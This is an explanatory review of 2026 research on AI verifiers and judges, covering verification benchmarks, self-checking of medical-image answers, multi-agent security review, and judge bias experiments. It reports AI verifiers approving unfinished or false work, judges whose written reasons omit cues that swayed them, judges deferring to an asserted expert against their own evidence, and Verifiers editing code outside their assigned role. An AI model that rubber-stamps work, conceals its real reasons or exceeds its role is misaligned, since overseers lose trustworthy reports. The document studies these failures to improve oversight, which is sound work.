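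Some of the false acceptances may be the grader's errors rather than the verifier's, because a submission fails if it misses a single check, and some of the checks may be wrong. The false acceptance rate was 38.7% on tasks whose graders had passed an audit, which suggests that faulty graders don't account for most of the false acceptances.

The missing verdicts are a larger source of uncertainty. Of 2,025 runs, 942 ended without a valid verdict because of software errors, timeouts or unfinished Verifier turns. Each model was the Verifier in 675 runs, but GPT-5.4 mini returned a verdict in 82% of them, Haiku in 49% and Gemini in 29%. The pooled rate therefore gives the most weight to GPT-5.4 mini, the least lenient model. The unweighted average of the three models' rates is 58%. Kim and colleagues also calculate a rate of 22.3% by counting every missing verdict as a rejection and treating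 all 942 submissions as bad. This is a reasonable lower estimate of how often the whole system approves bad work, but a poor measure of the Verifiers' judgement, because it credits them with rejections they never made.

People in the same position were no stricter. In 11 sessions with three human participants, the person acting as Verifier approved every submission, although none passed every check. The sample is small, many submissions were near misses, and the regrading could not fully reproduce one of the tests. Still, people evidently approve unfinished work too.

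### The same models as judges

No model in TeamBench judged the same submissions without the Verifier's role. The closest comparison is an audit in which the same three models saw the requirements and a summary of the files, then labelled 285 runs as passes or failures. The grader had passed 14.4% of these runs.

All three models were much stricter as judges than as Verifiers. As judges, Haiku passed 10.9% of these runs, GPT-5.4 mini 9.5% and Gemini 53.3%. If they had approved good and bad work at the same rates as they did as Verifiers, they would have passed about 66%, 45% and 78%.

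The difference may not be due to the Verifier's role, because the runs and the evidence the models saw were also different, and "judge" is a role too. A Verifier also receives messages from the Executor claiming the work is done. The stricter verdicts weren't clearly better, either. Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the grader on 82% and 83% of the runs, while a program that always answered "fail" would have agreed on about 86%.

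The audit also produced something like an echo verdict on a larger scale. Kim and colleagues at first included the grader's verdict in the prompt, and each model passed between 13.7% and 14.7% of the runs. The models' agreement with one another was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers removed the grader's verdict, agreement fell to 0.07. Agreement between judges who have all seen the same earlier verdict is therefore poor evidence that they checked.

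### What permissions changed

Verifiers tried to edit code far less often when the operating system enforced the roles, but the teams didn't keep to their roles better overall. The Executor took on planning work 416 times under enforcement and 261 times under prompts alone. The average share of turns that broke a role was 6.2% with enforcement and 6.4% without it.

Even the fall in editing may not be due to permissions alone, because the two conditions also differed in conversation history. The roles shared one history when only prompts defined them, but each had its own when permissions were enforced. A Verifier that has read the whole history of a repair may be more inclined to continue the repair. Kim and colleagues included a condition with enforced permissions and a shared history, but too many of its runs were lost to a usage limit to settle the question.

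The paper doesn't compare false acceptance rates with and without enforcement, so its experiment can't show whether enforcement made verdicts more accurate. There is little reason to expect a large improvement, because a permission that stops a Verifier from editing a file doesn't make it read the file.

### When the evidence leaves something out

A verifier can check carefully and still approve a false answer if its evidence is incomplete. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. One of its search tools returned at most 20 documents. A search for the year 1920 matched 4,772 documents, but the tool's output to the model began "Found 20 document(s)". If the assistant told a user that the archive held exactly 20 such documents, a verifier given the same output would have no evidence against the claim.

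Jeffries wrote one false answer for each of 40 cases and had three models judge the answers. The prompt began by telling each model that it verifies AI research assistants. Each model judged every answer twice, once with the tool's incomplete text and once with a repaired version that included the missing fact. The table shows how often the models accepted the false answers.

| What the incomplete text left out | Incomplete text | Repaired text |
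|---|---|---|
| The search had covered only part of a document | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The list of results was cut short | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| A page number was only an estimate | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| A number identified a document, not a page scan | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

In the first three rows, the role and the answer stayed the same, and all 90 verdicts changed with the evidence, so the role didn't stop the verifier from responding to the evidence in these cases. Some of the repaired texts also contained instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word was absent from a document, so the missing fact may not explain the whole change.

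The last row looks more like a failure to check. The repaired text had a short tag identifying the number as a document's, but the models still accepted it as a scan's number in nearly half the cases. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce the difference between the two kinds of number, because clearer text isn't enough.

The prompt may have caused some of the false acceptances, along with the incomplete text, because it asked whether the tool's output *supported* the answer, not whether the answer was *correct*. Jeffries separated the two causes by having two verifiers judge 46 false answers, which assistants had written from incomplete text, under every combination of question and evidence. This gave 92 verdicts per combination, and the table shows the share that accepted the false answer.

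| Question | Tool's text only | Tool's text and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Changing only the question didn't help, because a verifier can't compare an answer with facts it doesn't have. Adding only the facts left most of the false acceptances. Some of these may be correct replies to the question the verifier received, since an answer can match the tool's text and still be false. In those cases, whoever reads "supported" as "true" makes the mistake, not the verifier.

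The 0% shows that these verifiers could reject the selected answers, but not that they would judge well in general. All 46 answers were false, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored just as well. Testing correct answers under the same four conditions would have shown whether these verifiers were doing that. Jeffries also didn't test the models without the sentence that made them verifiers, so the experiment can't show whether the role made any difference.

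### Models checking their own answers about medical images

Access to the evidence doesn't guarantee that a verifier uses it. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation, always with access to the image it needed. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. False acceptance was more common than false rejection in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

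The models were too lenient, but they also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. The average results for the five datasets imply that they accepted about 84% of the right answers and 73% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they separated the two) of only about 0.4. A stricter threshold would have rejected many more wrong answers, but also nearly as many additional right ones.

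To test how much the verdicts depended on the image, Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar one from the same dataset and question type. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. Some replacements may have supported the same answer, since two chest X-rays can show the same condition. But if the approvals had depended on details of the original image, the models should have rejected many more of these answers after the replacement.

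All six models were also more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six without revealing which model had written each one. Even after they adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the verifier had written it.

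The prompt concealed the author, so the models can't have been reacting to being told whose work it was, as in the experiment on authors and reviewers of failed tasks. A simpler explanation is that a model makes the same mistake twice. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, they repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. Checking a solution to an equation can be easier than finding one, since the checker only has to substitute the numbers, but a model that checks whether a scan shows a fracture has to look for the fracture again.

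Models that check their own answers aren't always biased towards accepting them. In Tanveer's pilot with olympiad problems, Gemini rejected more than a third of its own correct answers. The difference between the two studies could come from the models, the tasks or the prompts, and neither study tested the same model without a reviewing role.

False acceptances can also accumulate when a model uses its own verdicts as feedback. Jin and colleagues had the models revise their answers over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but accepted by the verifier, while only 1.5% to 5.9% became correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

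### More than 80 agents and one test

Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all rely on the same false assumption. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) used groups of agents to look for security flaws in software, including OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The agents reported that OpenSSL's code for encrypted messages contained a Bleichenbacher padding oracle. This flaw lets an attacker send many altered messages and learn from the program's responses which ones have valid padding (filler in a fixed format) after decryption. The attacker can use this information to gradually work out the original message.

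According to Agarwal, more than 80 agents endorsed a claim about a flaw that did not exist, including some whose role was to refute such claims. Ten of the agents were dedicated reviewers, one of them a more capable model acting as arbiter. Another copy of the model, starting with a fresh context, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker would have learned nothing from them.

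All the agents had assumed that valid padding meant the program had recovered the real key. This is true of the original message, but an altered message that happens to have valid padding yields a wrong key, which then fails a later integrity check. To the attacker, the result looks the same as invalid padding.

If ten reviewers each had a 49% chance of approving a false claim and their errors were independent, all ten would approve only about one false claim in 1,200. Unanimous errors are far more likely when reviewers share an assumption. Telling some reviewers to refute the claim changes what they argue for, but it doesn't remove the assumption or supply the fact these reviewers needed, which none of them had gathered.

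Agarwal responded by requiring a practical test before reporting any security flaw. Over the whole campaign, the review process eliminated about 79% of some 171 suspected flaws. Earlier stages of argument eliminated most of those, so the figure doesn't measure the value of testing. One person ran the campaign, the procedure changed along the way, and no experiment tested the procedure with each part removed in turn.

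Two other cases from the campaign complicate the lesson. Reviewers unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because they believed an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes. An agent assigned instead to search for other ways to trigger the flaw found one that needed only 4.8 kilobytes. In the other case, a test appeared to confirm a leak in an encryption library, but it had measured its own calculation instead of the library's. Practical tests therefore need checking too, though it is usually easier to see what a test measured than why ten reviewers agreed.

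### Evidence before the verdict

Several designs try to stop a model from approving work before it has found evidence. Jin and colleagues propose one such design, MirageCheck, which re-examines only the answers the verifier has accepted. The model first answers the question again without seeing the original answer. It then turns the disagreement into a neutral question about the image, such as which side a shadow is on. A fresh copy of the model records what the image shows without seeing either answer. Finally, the model decides which answer this observation supports, and the approval stands only if it supports the original answer.

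MirageCheck lowered average false acceptance to 39.5%, from about 73% with plain self-verification and 58.9% with the strongest rival method. (Jin and colleagues report an improvement of 14.6 percentage points over the rival, but their averages imply 19.4.) Much of the gain over plain self-verification came from greater strictness, since the models also accepted fewer right answers, about 62% instead of 84%. If they had only become stricter, however, the same fall in false acceptance would have left only about 55% of right answers accepted, so they also became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the models revised their answers over five rounds, MirageCheck kept accuracy at 41.3%, preventing the decline but not improving accuracy.

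*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that judges an agent's work against a list of criteria and checks each piece of evidence separately. It has access to the final files and the trace, a record of what the agent did. An investigating model produces a claim, such as that an account lookup returned $200, and the location of the evidence for it. The software retrieves that passage and compares exact values mechanically, so the claim fails if the record shows $250. It gives claims that need interpretation to another model, which receives only the claim and the passage. The system accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it, and it marks a criterion as unmet if the investigation runs out of budget.

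On 2,586 human-labelled criteria, Sauron caught 97% of the unmet criteria, compared with 94% for Gandalf, the strongest rival. When Sauron marked a criterion as unmet, it was right 94% of the time, compared with Gandalf's 90%. The gap was wider in a second test with 637 pairs of runs, each made up of a clean run and a version with a deliberate fault, such as a fabricated claim of success.

| System | Faulty runs caught | Clean runs flagged |
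|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, with the trace | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, with the trace | 74% | 7% |
| Gandalf, without the trace | 52% | 43% |

Access to the trace made a large difference to Gandalf, which suggests that many apparent failures of judgement occur because the verifier can't see what the agent did. Sanayei and colleagues found the same when they removed parts of Sauron. Without the trace, the F1 score, which combines the share of unmet criteria caught with the share of "unmet" verdicts that are right, fell from 0.96 to about 0.81. Without the separate checks on individual claims, it fell only to 0.93, and the system cost 40% less to run. Removing the trace therefore lowered the score about five times as much as removing the claim checks.

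The system's own developers reported these results and built the fault test. Every run in these two tests came from one agent working as a personal assistant. Sauron also did better than two rivals on an outside collection of real agent errors, although the rivals cost less with the same model.

### Verdicts that no model can award

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets no model approve a piece of work. Different models extract the claims in a submission, list what the task requires, propose checks, run them and review the results. The model that lists the requirements never sees the agent's own account of the work, so the agent can't narrow the requirements to what it managed to do. A fixed program then calculates the verdict from the results.

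| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every check succeeds with conclusive evidence, some of it from the delivered work itself |
| Supported | Every check succeeds, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | Some checks are impossible, or an advisory requirement fails, and the other checks succeed |
| Unverified | A check does not finish, or all the evidence comes from the log of the run |
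| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that the work violates an essential requirement |

These rules would block the approval in the example at the start of this section. A log showing that the program's author had entered a command to set a 90-day limit would leave the work unverified. A check could pass only if it examined the settings file or the behaviour of the finished program. However, models still choose the requirements and the checks, so the system can approve bad work if the models overlook a requirement.

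Sun and colleagues tested the system on 89 computer tasks. An agent attempted each task five times, and the verifier had to choose the best attempt. The choice mattered in 36 tasks, where some attempts were right and others wrong. The system succeeded on 30 of these, compared with 24 for a method in which the same model scored the attempts from their transcripts. Over all 89 tasks, the totals were 80 and 74. The scoring method had trouble separating the attempts. It gave 139 of the 180 attempts at those 36 tasks a score between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

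The comparison may favour the new system because of how it handles ties. Sun and colleagues counted a task as a success if any of the top-ranked attempts was right. The new system has only five verdicts and breaks ties only by the number of failed advisory requirements, so attempts can easily share first place, whereas finely graded scores seldom tie. A verifier that ranked all five attempts equally would have succeeded on all 36 tasks. How much of the six-task lead reflects better judgement therefore depends on how often attempts tied for first place.

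## Verdicts formed before the evidence is weighed

The pre-emption claim is that the role causes the verdict, and the model then composes reasons to fit it. Suppose a critic has to decide whether an inspection report supports reopening a bridge, and it concludes that the report doesn't, citing the one worn bolt mentioned there. If the critic would have reached the same verdict without the bolt by finding some other reason, the bolt didn't cause the verdict.

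### What pre-emption predicts

Pre-emption makes three predictions, but each could also come true for another reason.

| Prediction | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| The verdict stays the same when the evidence changes | The model can't understand the evidence in any role |
| The model's reasons leave out the role | The role moved the threshold, and the model described only the evidence |
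| Researchers can read a verdict inside the model before it has processed the evidence | The model leans one way at first but would change its verdict if the evidence pointed the other way |

The first prediction, that changing the evidence will not change the verdict, matters most. Jeffries's results contradict it in 90 cases, where the verifiers changed every verdict once the tool's text included the missing fact. The results for models that checked answers about medical images fit it better, because those models still accepted most of the wrong answers after the image changed. Neither study isolated the effect of assigning the role.

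The third prediction is testable because a language model's internal state at one word can't depend on later words. If the prompt gives the role and the claim before the evidence, the state just before the evidence can't be affected by it. A verdict readable from that state might come from the role or from what the model learned about the claim in training. It would be evidence of the role's influence only if it differed between roles for the same claim.

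The experiments described below changed cues related to an epistemic role, but not the role itself. The cues were a warning about consequences, a label on a text, an earlier reviewer's verdict, a proposed answer, what a second source said, and an instruction to commit to a strategy. The experiments can show that parts of the chain are possible, but not that a role starts it.

### Influences that judges leave out of their reasons

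Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges change their verdicts when told what the consequences will be. Three models labelled 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. The responses included clearly safe answers, refusals, subtly harmful answers and overtly harmful ones. The baseline system prompt said only that the model was a helpful AI assistant. Three other versions added a short warning. One said that low scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained, another that low scores would lead to its permanent removal, and the third that high scores would lead to its deployment to millions of users.

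The largest change on the two safety collections, HarmBench and WildGuard, came from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which labelled 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench responses unsafe at baseline and 23.3% with the warning about millions of users. This drop probably overstates the effect, because it is the most extreme of 72 comparisons and the judge's output was partly random.

The typical change was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report that unsafe labels fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the warning, but their detailed results for the same two collections imply falls of only 0.3 to 2.6 points. The average fall was 2.7 points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard.

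The responses themselves still determined most verdicts. Under every warning, Qwen2.5-72B labelled at least 92% of the overtly harmful HarmBench responses unsafe, but only 7.3% of the clearly safe ones. A slightly more lenient threshold would explain this pattern even if the model formed no verdicts before weighing the evidence.

It's also unclear whether the stated consequences caused the change. Gupta and colleagues expected the warning about millions of users to make judges stricter, but on HarmBench it made them more lenient, as the other two warnings did. Perhaps the judges responded to something all three warnings shared, such as the announcement of an important evaluation. The experiment didn't test this by including a neutral text of the same length.

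The DeepSeek-R1 judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these passages for words about consequences and found none. A fault in the search could explain this result as well as a real absence could, though a real absence would be striking evidence of a hidden influence. The search terms included "production", "consequence" and "permanently", which should turn up occasionally in any long discussion of dangerous chemicals. The detailed results also cover only about 3,460 of this judge's verdicts under the warnings, fewer than the 4,560 passages reportedly searched.

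*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used a better control. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better response in each of 100 pairs of answers to questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each response had a label stating when or by whom it was written, and the researchers made a second version of each prompt with the two labels swapped. Both versions contained the same labels, so length can't explain a difference. The table shows how often the judges chose the first response.

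| Judge and material | Labels compared | First response has the first label | First response has the second label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 2025 and 1950 | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| Gemini, answers | 2025 and 1950 | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| GPT-4o, answers | Expert and unknown source | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
| GPT-4o, stories | 2025 and 1950 | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
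| Gemini, stories | 2025 and 1950 | 77% | 73% | 4 points |
| GPT-4o, stories | Human and language model | 78% | 62% | 16 points |
| Gemini, stories | Human and language model | 83% | 61% | 22 points |

The judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness as reasons for their choices, but never cited a label. GPT-4o's reasons did not reveal that at least 30 of its 100 choices between answers depended on the date.

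The prompt partly explains this silence. Its instructions were to consider correctness and clarity, and to give a brief reason after the choice, as in the verdict-first prompts for code review. The date was also somewhat relevant, since an explanation from 1950 may be outdated. This may be why the date mattered more for answers than for stories.

Marioriyad and colleagues called the model an expert evaluator in every version, so the role can't explain the shifts. Their result shows that a judge's reasons can omit a large influence on its verdict. A judge that considered the label but gave the text more weight would also produce these figures, so they don't show that the judge ignored the text.

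### An asserted verdict and an instruction to check

Judges can also defer to a cue openly. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four models as judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. The models judged whether an agent had completed its task, on about 980 items from five collections. They judged each item three times, and the majority verdict counted. They then repeated this with a sentence added to the system prompt stating that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

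| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |

The sentence had a large effect but didn't determine the verdict by itself, or both columns would be close to 100%. All four judges also yielded to the supposed expert more often when the expert was right, which suggests that the evidence still influenced them. They may just have been less sure of their wrong verdicts, but even then their confidence would have depended partly on the evidence.

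Some deference to the expert was reasonable. Brown and colleagues describe the sentence as irrelevant to the correct verdict, since they invented the expert. But the judges couldn't know that, and a real expert's opinion would be evidence. Deference is much harder to defend once a judge has confirmed with its own tools that the expert is wrong.

This happened in a task where an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the sentence, the judge confirmed all 200 records and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. With it, the judge confirmed the same records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the work with a confidence of 0.7, explaining that it was deferring to the expert.

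Here the judge reached the right conclusion from the evidence and then abandoned it, the reverse of the order in pre-emption. Brown and colleagues had three models classify the harmful reversals, and this pattern accounted for 75% of Opus's and 67% of Sonnet's. Opus was one of the three classifiers and broke ties, so these shares are approximate.

In other reversals, the judge seems to have reached a verdict before weighing the evidence. One judge confirmed that a text-editing script met every stated criterion. It then guessed at what the expert might have disliked and marked the script down because two of its three macros were trivial, although the task allowed trivial macros. In another case, an agent had analysed an invented table of 12 employees instead of the real database of about 300,000. The judge originally made 30 tool calls, found the real tables and scored the work 25% complete.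 When the prompt stated that the work was complete, the judge stopped after 11 calls and scored it 95%.

Reversals were more common in longer investigations for both Claude judges, but less common for the two open-weight judges. The Claude result could mean that investigating longer gave the judge more material to justify the expert's verdict, or that a judge investigates longer when its findings conflict with information in the prompt.

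Brown and colleagues then compared asserting a fault with asking the judge to check for it. Sonnet read records of failed tasks and marked each type of error on a fixed list of seven or nine as present or absent. The measure was the share of previously unmarked error types that Sonnet marked after the researchers added a cue:

(marked with cue − marked without cue) / (types on the list − marked without cue)

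| Cue | Share of remaining error types marked |
|---|---|
| An expert has pre-screened the record, and it exhibits these errors | 65% |
| Treat the record as one that an expert has pre-screened and that exhibits these errors | 46% |
| An expert flagged these errors, which should be verified | 22% |
| The same request to verify, worded as a command | 24% |

If Sonnet had marked two of seven types without a cue, the strongest assertion would add about three more, and either request to verify would add about one. The true gap between the effects of asserting and asking may be wider, because at least the first request still included the claim that an expert had flagged the errors. A note that named a source but contained no assertion had about the same effect as filler of equal length.

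The effect also depended on how the assertion was worded. It ranged from 80% when the note named a domain expert to 38% when it named an earlier language-model judge. In another comparison, it ranged from 62% for errors "definitely" present to 22% for errors "possibly" present. These figures don't measure accuracy, because the researchers had no reference labels for the error types. The tasks had failed, so some of the extra marks may have been correct.

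These results suggest that a role does most harm when it comes with a claim about the answer, as in "you are a critic reviewing a flawed draft" rather than just "you are a critic". The coding agents' needless edits to programs that were already correct fit this suggestion, since the agents had bug reports describing a bug that was no longer there. But Brown and colleagues used only Sonnet for this comparison and kept the judge's role constant, so they didn't test whether a role alone would have less effect than a claim that the answer is flawed.

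A false claim may also mislead a judge more often in a critic's prompt than in an advocate's. In four of the five collections, judges reversed more correct verdicts when the claim asserted failure than when it asserted success. For database tasks, they reversed 61% after a claim of failure and 34% after a claim of success. The exception was SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of software repairs, where the rates were 21% and 36%.

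A warning that earlier verdicts might be unreliable cut Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful corrections from 30% to 12%. The warning therefore made Sonnet less responsive to the supposed expert, whether the expert was right or wrong.

### When a model's own check does not govern its answer

A model whose role leads it to a verdict before it weighs the evidence might still be able to judge that evidence correctly. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured this kind of gap between a model's ability to judge evidence and its use of that ability. In three separate tasks, each model solved a problem unaided, judged whether a proposed answer to it was valid, and solved it after a user or a software tool had proposed that answer.

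Their measure of whether the check governs the answer is the recruitment gain, ρ. Let V be the strength of the model's own verdict when it judges the proposed answer in isolation:

V = ln[P(valid) / P(invalid)]

The check then contributes ρ × V to the log-odds that the model adopts the proposed answer instead of the correct one. Suppose a model is 90% sure the answer is invalid, so V is −2.2. The check divides the odds of adoption by nine if ρ is 1, but doesn't change them if ρ is 0, however accurate the check is.

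The clearest gap appeared in logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. Checking a proposed solution means going through the list once, while finding a solution can be very hard. When allowed to write out their working, eleven of twelve models rejected 90% to 100% of the invalid solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. When asked to solve the puzzles with the same solutions offered as proposals, the models adopted 93% to 100% of those they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted every invalid solution, though it had rejected all of them when checking them in isolation.

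The models checked and solved in separate conversations, so when solving they failed to repeat the check rather than ignoring a rejection they could see. They also had few alternatives to offer, since the weakest solver could complete only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided. The rejection rates cover only invalid solutions, so a model that called everything invalid would score 100%. But in a fairer test on single conditions, eleven models had balanced accuracies of 67% to 100%, so most could do some real checking.

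A similar gap appeared in physics and biology problems. In 34 of 42 model-task combinations, the models' adoption rate for wrong answers they had rejected was less than one percentage point from their rate for wrong answers in general. Gemma-4-31B was a partial exception. On circuit and gene-reading problems, it adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to reply at once. When it could reason first, it adopted 45% in the shortest third of its replies and 21% in the longest third.

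A verifier could have the same gap, recognizing faulty work when asked about it directly but approving it when its instructions make the verdict one step in a larger job. Kawada and Kellis varied the proposed answer and its source but not the model's epistemic role, so they didn't test whether a role widens the gap.

Another of their measurements bears on whether an early leaning survives new information. Let q(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before it sees a proposal, and p(y) the probability afterwards. Their model is

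p(y) ∝ q(y)^w × exp(φ(y))

where φ(y) is the push from the proposal and w is the weight of the model's initial leaning. An ideal Bayesian reasoner has a w of 1. Across nine models on arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their initial leanings too little weight. Pre-emption would need the opposite, an initial leaning that new information can't dislodge.

The initial leaning still affected which proposals succeeded. Gemma-4-31B accepted 65% of proposals that matched its own most common wrong answer, but only 6% of comparable wrong answers that it had not produced. A role that gives a model an initial leaning could similarly make the model too ready to accept a bad argument for the conclusion it already favours. These experiments did not test this with a critic or an advocate.

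### Reading a verdict inside the model

Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, looked for a verdict in the internal states of Qwen3.5-4B. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an intermediate state makes the model more likely to produce. They added up the probabilities of words expressing support (such as "true"), refutation ("false") and hedging ("maybe").

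Their first experiment had 20 prompts in each of three conditions. In one condition, an authoritative source asserted a true fact and a weaker source denied it. Refutation words became thousands of times more probable than in plain factual prompts, then less probable near the model's output. The model appeared to have formed a verdict and then suppressed it. Hedging words also became more probable when a user stated a false belief. When the researchers repeated the measurements with matched wording, all three findings changed.

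| First reading | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting sources make the model refute the claim internally | The same wording with sources that agree | Refutation words still became hundreds to thousands of times more probable |
| A user's false belief makes the model hedge internally | The same wording with true beliefs | No detectable difference in hedging |
| The model suppresses its internal verdict | Letting the model continue the text | It stated a verdict in 17 of 20 cases |

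Grammar produced most of the effect. When a sentence ends "the claim that X is", the next word is likely to be one such as "true" or "false", regardless of the evidence in the sources. A role instruction also changes the wording of a prompt, so if a study finds that a critic's internal states differ from a neutral control's, the difference could easily be due to the wording rather than the role.

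One measure survived. If F is the total probability of refutation words and T that of support words, the balance is

B = log₁₀ F − log₁₀ T

Wording that raises both totals equally leaves B unchanged. B favoured refutation in 18 of the 20 prompts with conflicting sources and support in 17 of the 20 with agreeing sources.

This is evidence that the content of the sources affects an internal verdict, but not that the model weighs the sources well. The model often labeled true claims false when the second, weaker source contradicted them, so B may mostly reflect the last source. Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues took their reading near the end of the prompt, after both sources, so it can't show a verdict that precedes the evidence. The study also didn't vary the model's role.

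Similar internal states across repeated attempts at a task may be another sign of an early verdict. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for facts, and compared its internal states across runs at the fourth step. When the states were more alike, the runs tended to vary less in length (correlation −0.35).

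Much of the result is explained by the runs often having found the same evidence. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation in length better than the internal states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After the researchers accounted for the text, the correlation with internal states was 0.09 and no longer significant. The average similarity of internal states was 0.90 for questions the model answered correctly and 0.93 for those it consistently got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Similar internal states therefore suggest that the model's behaviour is stable, but they don't show that its answers are correct.

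The study also couldn't show that any commitment was premature. A commitment is premature if the agent later finds evidence that should make it change course, but it doesn't. Mehta and Datta compared separate runs only at the fourth step, so they couldn't tell whether any agent did this. By then, the agents had already searched three times and seen some evidence.

An instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy came closer to manipulating commitment directly, though it didn't name a role or a preferred answer. Runs with the instruction varied 28% less than runs with neutral filler of the same length. But the filler runs varied more than the standard agent's, and the difference in variability between runs with the instruction and the standard agent's runs was not significant after statistical correction. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction and 92.3% for the standard agent.

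### Whether a readable verdict controls the answer

A verdict that researchers can detect inside a model before it weighs the evidence might still have no effect on its answer. Kawada and Kellis found an example in arithmetic, where a wrong last digit is enough to rule out a proposed answer. Both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B had an internal pattern that separated proposals with the right last digit from those with a wrong one. The pattern was somewhat clearer in Llama, but Llama did not use it. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern, Gemma's acceptance of proposed answers rose from 37% to 53%, while Llama's barely changed.

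They also tested whether a model's stated verdict follows its answer. On 60 problems, Llama adopted a wrong proposal 28 times. When they replaced its internal state at the point of decision with one from a run in which it had not adopted the proposal, adoptions fell to zero. They asked Llama to judge the proposal both before and after it answered.

| | Adopted the proposal | Called it correct before answering | Called it correct after answering |
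|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 28 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Internal state replaced | 0 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The replacement changed the answer, and the later verdict changed with it. This is the most direct evidence for the last step in the chain, in which a model composes its account to fit a decision it has already made. A less troubling explanation is that Llama could read its own answer by then and, having just answered 127, had good reason to call 137 incorrect. Llama also gave a one-word judgement without reasons, and the researchers changed its internal state directly, which is a much stronger intervention than telling it that it is a critic.

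## When evidence overrides a role and when a role improves judgement

In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) found that models mostly dropped a role once they had judged that the facts were against it. This suggests that a model given the role of charitable advocate would not defend a false statement as readily as a true one. A role may also improve verdicts, for instance by making an overly agreeable model stricter.

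### Advocates that changed sides

Dietrich studied TRUST, a system in which three models assess political statements in the roles of critical, balanced and charitable advocate. The critical advocate looks for evidence and arguments against a statement, while the charitable advocate looks for what is valid or well-meant in it. One of the 30 English statements was that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run. Each advocate received a fact-check of the statement. Gemini 2.5 Flash had written five versions of the fact-check, and Mistral Large had merged them into one.

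The advocate then wrote its reasoning and scored the statement's facts from −2 to +2, where −1 means selectively distorted, 0 means opinion or unverifiable, +1 means largely plausible and +2 means verified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the charitable role and Gemini 2.5 Flash took the critical one, each for 150 runs. Mistral Large then classified the stance of each piece of reasoning.

The table gives the number of runs with a charitable, neutral and critical stance, in that order, worked out from Dietrich's percentages and averages.

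| Advocate's score for the facts | Charitable role (Claude) | Critical role (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | no runs | 0 / 0 / 22 |
| −1 | 0 / 18 / 57 | 7 / 9 / 56 |
| 0 | 18 / 17 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 0 |
| +1 | 40 / 0 / 0 | 32 / 0 / 0 |
| +2 | no runs | 22 / 0 / 0 |

(Another breakdown in the paper gives slightly different counts for the charitable role, but the pattern is the same.)

The stance followed the factual score much more closely than it followed the role. When the score was +1, both advocates wrote charitable reasoning every time. When it was −1, the charitable advocate wrote critical reasoning in 76% of runs and the critical advocate in 78%.

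Dietrich's results give no sign that either role withstands contrary facts better than the other. The charitable advocate never kept to its role at a score of −1, where the facts oppose it, and neither did the critical advocate at +1, where the facts oppose that role. Dietrich sees an asymmetry because the critical advocate kept to its role 78% of the time at −1, and compares this with Karl Popper's view that one counterexample can refute a universal claim but no number of confirmations can prove it. However, the facts favour the critical role at −1, so the fair comparison is with the critical advocate at +1.

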